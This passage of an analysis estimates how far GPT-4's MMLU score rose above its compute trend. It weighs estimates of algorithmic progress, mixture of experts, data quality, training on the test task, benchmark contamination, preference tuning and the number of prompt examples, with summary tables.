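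Later estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the 2024 fit assumes all developers have equally good methods in a given year. A developer with better methods may train on more data, or may use less because it can compete with less, and either choice distorts the estimate. In controlled experiments, extra data lowers loss with an exponent of about 0.37, but the exponent in the 2024 fit is 0.04. Whitfill's rough first guess is therefore that the fit overstates the rate of progress ninefold. The fit could also understate it. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which choice was more common.

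In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used test scores instead of loss. They measured how much ability rises with extra compute within three Llama families, each of which Meta trained with a single recipe, and attributed the remaining growth in ability to better methods. Their central estimate of the gain from better methods is 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x.

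Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations, extrapolated the savings to larger scales and estimated algorithmic progress at 2.1x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026 that relies heavily on their results, argues that progress has been only about 30% a year since 2018, not counting the switch to the Transformer, the network design that all GPT models use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

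| Estimate | Gain per year | GPT-4 over GPT-3 | GPT-4 over PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill, ninefold correction | 1.1x | 1.4x | 1.1x |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 1.3x | 2.1x | 1.3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 8x | 2.0x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7x | 16x | 2.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 150x | 5x |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x | 620x | 9x |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher figure, but it measures the decline in the compute that later models need to match a score another model has already reached. Later models can learn from the outputs of stronger ones, whereas OpenAI had no stronger model to copy when it trained GPT-4.

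### Where the algorithmic gain went

The log-odds trend from GPT-3 through PaLM predicts an MMLU score of 87% for GPT-4 from compute alone. If better methods had the same effect as multiplying the model's compute by 2.5, the trend predicts 91%, which is 5 points above GPT-4's actual score.

That calculation counts some progress twice. The slope of the trend already includes some algorithmic progress, because developers also improved their methods in the 22 months between GPT-3 and PaLM. At the 2024 rate, PaLM had 50 times GPT-3's effective compute, and GPT-4 had 21 times PaLM's. A trend in effective compute then predicts 84% for GPT-4, almost 3 points below its actual score.

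But this assumes that Google's methods for PaLM were average for 2022, which they probably were not. Google trained PaLM on very little text for its size, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. If PaLM's methods were no better than GPT-3's and GPT-4 had the full 16x advantage over both, the predicted score becomes 96%, which is higher than the errors in MMLU's answer key allow. GPT-4's residual can therefore be anything from +3 to −10 points, depending on how up to date PaLM's methods were. The −10 is also largely due to GPT-3's low score, which was 9 points below McAleese's line and makes the trend steep.

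A list of individual improvements is more useful here than a yearly average. Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360x saving in training compute between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 352 came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with Transformers. This saving grows with scale, so a developer who switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger models would still seem to make algorithmic progress every year. GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 are all Transformers, so the switch gave none of them an advantage over the others.

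Two of the remaining improvements matter for GPT-4. Dividing compute between model size and training text as DeepMind did for Chinchilla reduces the compute needed by about 3.7x, and using a mixture of experts instead of a dense Transformer reduces it by about 2x. Together they give a gain of about 7x over GPT-3, less than half of what the 2024 rate implies. The corrected MMLU prediction of 86.7% already accounts for Chinchilla's division, so it leaves out only the doubling from the mixture of experts, which would add about 3 points. But these estimates come from small experiments and from other people's models. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters.

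The effect of better data is harder to estimate. Epoch AI argues that better data may explain much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data, but they cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. If OpenAI's data was three times as efficient as its predecessors', it would have added about 5 points on MMLU. OpenAI disclosed too little about the data for outsiders to check whether it was that efficient.

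### Training on the test task

Some apparent progress may come from training on the kind of question a test contains. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2024) distinguish this from contamination, in which a model trains on the test's own questions. Without using those questions, a developer might add multiple-choice exercises to the training data or choose data sources by how much they raise MMLU scores. The researchers consider this legitimate, but it distorts comparisons between models that had different amounts of such training.

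They took 56 open models that had not been through post-training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports around then, and fitted

accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × newer

Here C is training compute, and the score stays at chance until log C passes the threshold c. "Newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K, a test of school math problems.

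Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant. They also recreated the gap by giving the extra training to older models alone.

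Estimates of algorithmic progress from MMLU are less convincing if models have practiced multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI infers a rate of 2x to 5x a year from gpt-oss-20b, a recent OpenAI model that scored far higher on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same compute. Some of that difference could come from such practice.

Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same adjustment for GPT-4, because it requires training the base model further and OpenAI never released GPT-4's weights (the parameter values that training changes). Google and DeepMind did not release the weights of PaLM and Chinchilla either, so even OpenAI could adjust only its own model's scores when comparing GPT-4 with them.

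The open models suggest how large the effect could be. For a model scoring about 50%, a gain of 7 points is 0.28 in log-odds, which is worth about 4 points at GPT-4's level. GPT-4 would have gained that much only if OpenAI had trained it like the newer open models and the baseline models had not been trained that way, but by date GPT-4 belongs with the older open models.

OpenAI discloses in its technical report that it mixed parts of the training sets of two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, into GPT-4's main training data. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%, a gain of 2.2 in log-odds, which is more than twice the gain on MMLU. Prompting may explain part of the gain, since OpenAI had GPT-4 reason step by step and lists no such instruction for GPT-3.5. OpenAI places the result between ordinary prompting and tuning for the test. GSM8K is therefore a poor guide to whether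 GPT-4 scored above its compute trend.

### Contamination

OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for test questions by taking three random 50-character strings from each question, ignoring spaces and symbols, and looking for matches. For MMLU, it checked a sample of 1,000 questions and found matches for about 0.6%. Even if GPT-4 answered all of the matched questions correctly only because it had seen them, they raised its score by about 0.6 points at most.

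Matches were more common in the exams, but GPT-4 did not reliably do better on the matched questions. On the LSAT, 39% of the questions matched, and GPT-4 got 64% of those right, compared with 84% of the others. In the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, removing the matched questions lowered GPT-4's score from 73% to 60%, but only ten questions remained. OpenAI searched for the text of the questions, not their answers, so a match doesn't mean GPT-4 had seen the solution.

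OpenAI did not search the post-training data for test questions, though it considered that data too small to matter. It also discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had accidentally entered the training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its results.

Translated questions can partly test whether a model memorised a benchmark word for word. OpenAI machine-translated MMLU, and GPT-4 beat earlier models' best English score in 24 of 26 languages. That result would be very unlikely if its lead came from memorising the English questions verbatim, though it might still have recognised their content.

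Reworded copies are a more serious possibility, because OpenAI's search would miss most of them. Researchers searched a sample of the open training data of Olmo 3, a later model, and found at least one equivalent problem for 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. When they tuned models on reworded copies of test questions, scores rose by up to 22 points, and in some experiments they rose just as much on questions whose copies the models had not seen. This work did not cover GPT-4 or MMLU, so its numbers can't be applied directly to them.

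If a tenth of MMLU's questions had reworded copies in GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 got all of those right, its score on the rest was 84.9%, or 1.5 points below the published 86.4%. If a quarter had copies, its score on the rest was about 82%. GPT-4's lead over PaLM would shrink by less than these differences, because Google also trained PaLM on internet text, which probably included some of the same copies.

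### Post-training and prompting

Tuning GPT-4 on human preferences barely changed its average exam result. OpenAI gave the model 28 multiple-choice exams and exam sections before and after this tuning, and the average went from 73.7% to 74.0%. Individual results changed much more. Thirteen rose, including AP Chemistry (58% to 72%), and fifteen fell, including AP Microeconomics (90% to 77%). Given that scatter, the standard error of the average change is about 1.3 points, so an average effect of more than 3 points in either direction is unlikely.

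Preference tuning cannot have raised GPT-4's score of 86.4% on MMLU, because OpenAI used the untuned model for that test. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the untuned GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but tuning improved it greatly.

The number of worked examples in the prompt also varied between models. On MMLU, GPT-4 and PaLM both got five, so that comparison is fair. On ARC, OpenAI gave 25 examples to GPT-4 and compared it with a PaLM score that used eight. On DROP, GPT-4 got three and PaLM got one. GPT-4 was above Finnveden's curve on ARC but below it on DROP, so extra examples did not guarantee a better result. But in Martínez's repeat of the multiple-choice bar exam, worked examples raised the score by almost 9 points.

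### How errors could cancel

The factors other than compute that likely affected GPT-4's MMLU score would all have raised it. If their effects were large and GPT-4 still got only the score predicted from its raw compute, something else must have lowered its score.

Suppose that GPT-4 gained 3 points from its mixture of experts, 4 from practice at multiple-choice questions and 1.5 from reworded copies, and that the baseline models gained nothing from any of these. Compute would then account for a score of only 78%, while the log-odds trend predicts 87%. An error in the compute estimate could not explain the difference, because the trend reaches 78% at about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of the lowest total that the leaked hardware figures support. OpenAI's reported reuse of training text might explain some of it. More likely, the baseline models benefited from some of the same things, in which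 case the trend already includes those gains.

Smaller errors could cancel unnoticed. If GPT-4 actually used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the corrected MMLU prediction would be 1.5 points lower. If its training data also included reworded copies of a tenth of the questions, they would raise its score by the same amount, and the residual would be unchanged.

The table shows how each cause would change GPT-4's residual against raw compute. Sizes are for MMLU unless the table names another test.

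| Cause | Direction | Rough size | Confidence in the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better division of compute between model size and text | Up against PaLM; none in the corrected prediction, which allows for it | 7 points | Fair, if the leaked design is right |
| Mixture of experts | Up | 3 points | Low; the estimate comes from other models |
| Better data | Up | 0 to 5 points | Very low; OpenAI disclosed little about the data |
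| Training on the test task | Up | 0 to 4 points; probably more on GSM8K | Low; outsiders cannot adjust GPT-4 |
| Exact copies of questions | Up | At most 0.6 points | Good, within the limits of OpenAI's search |
| Reworded copies of questions | Up | 1.5 points if a tenth of questions had copies | Very low; nobody outside OpenAI can search the data |
| Preference tuning | None on MMLU; up or down on single exams | 0.3 points on the average exam | Good |
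| Number of worked examples | None against PaLM on MMLU; probably up on ARC and DROP | Almost 9 points on the bar exam's multiple-choice half | Fair for the bar exam, low elsewhere |
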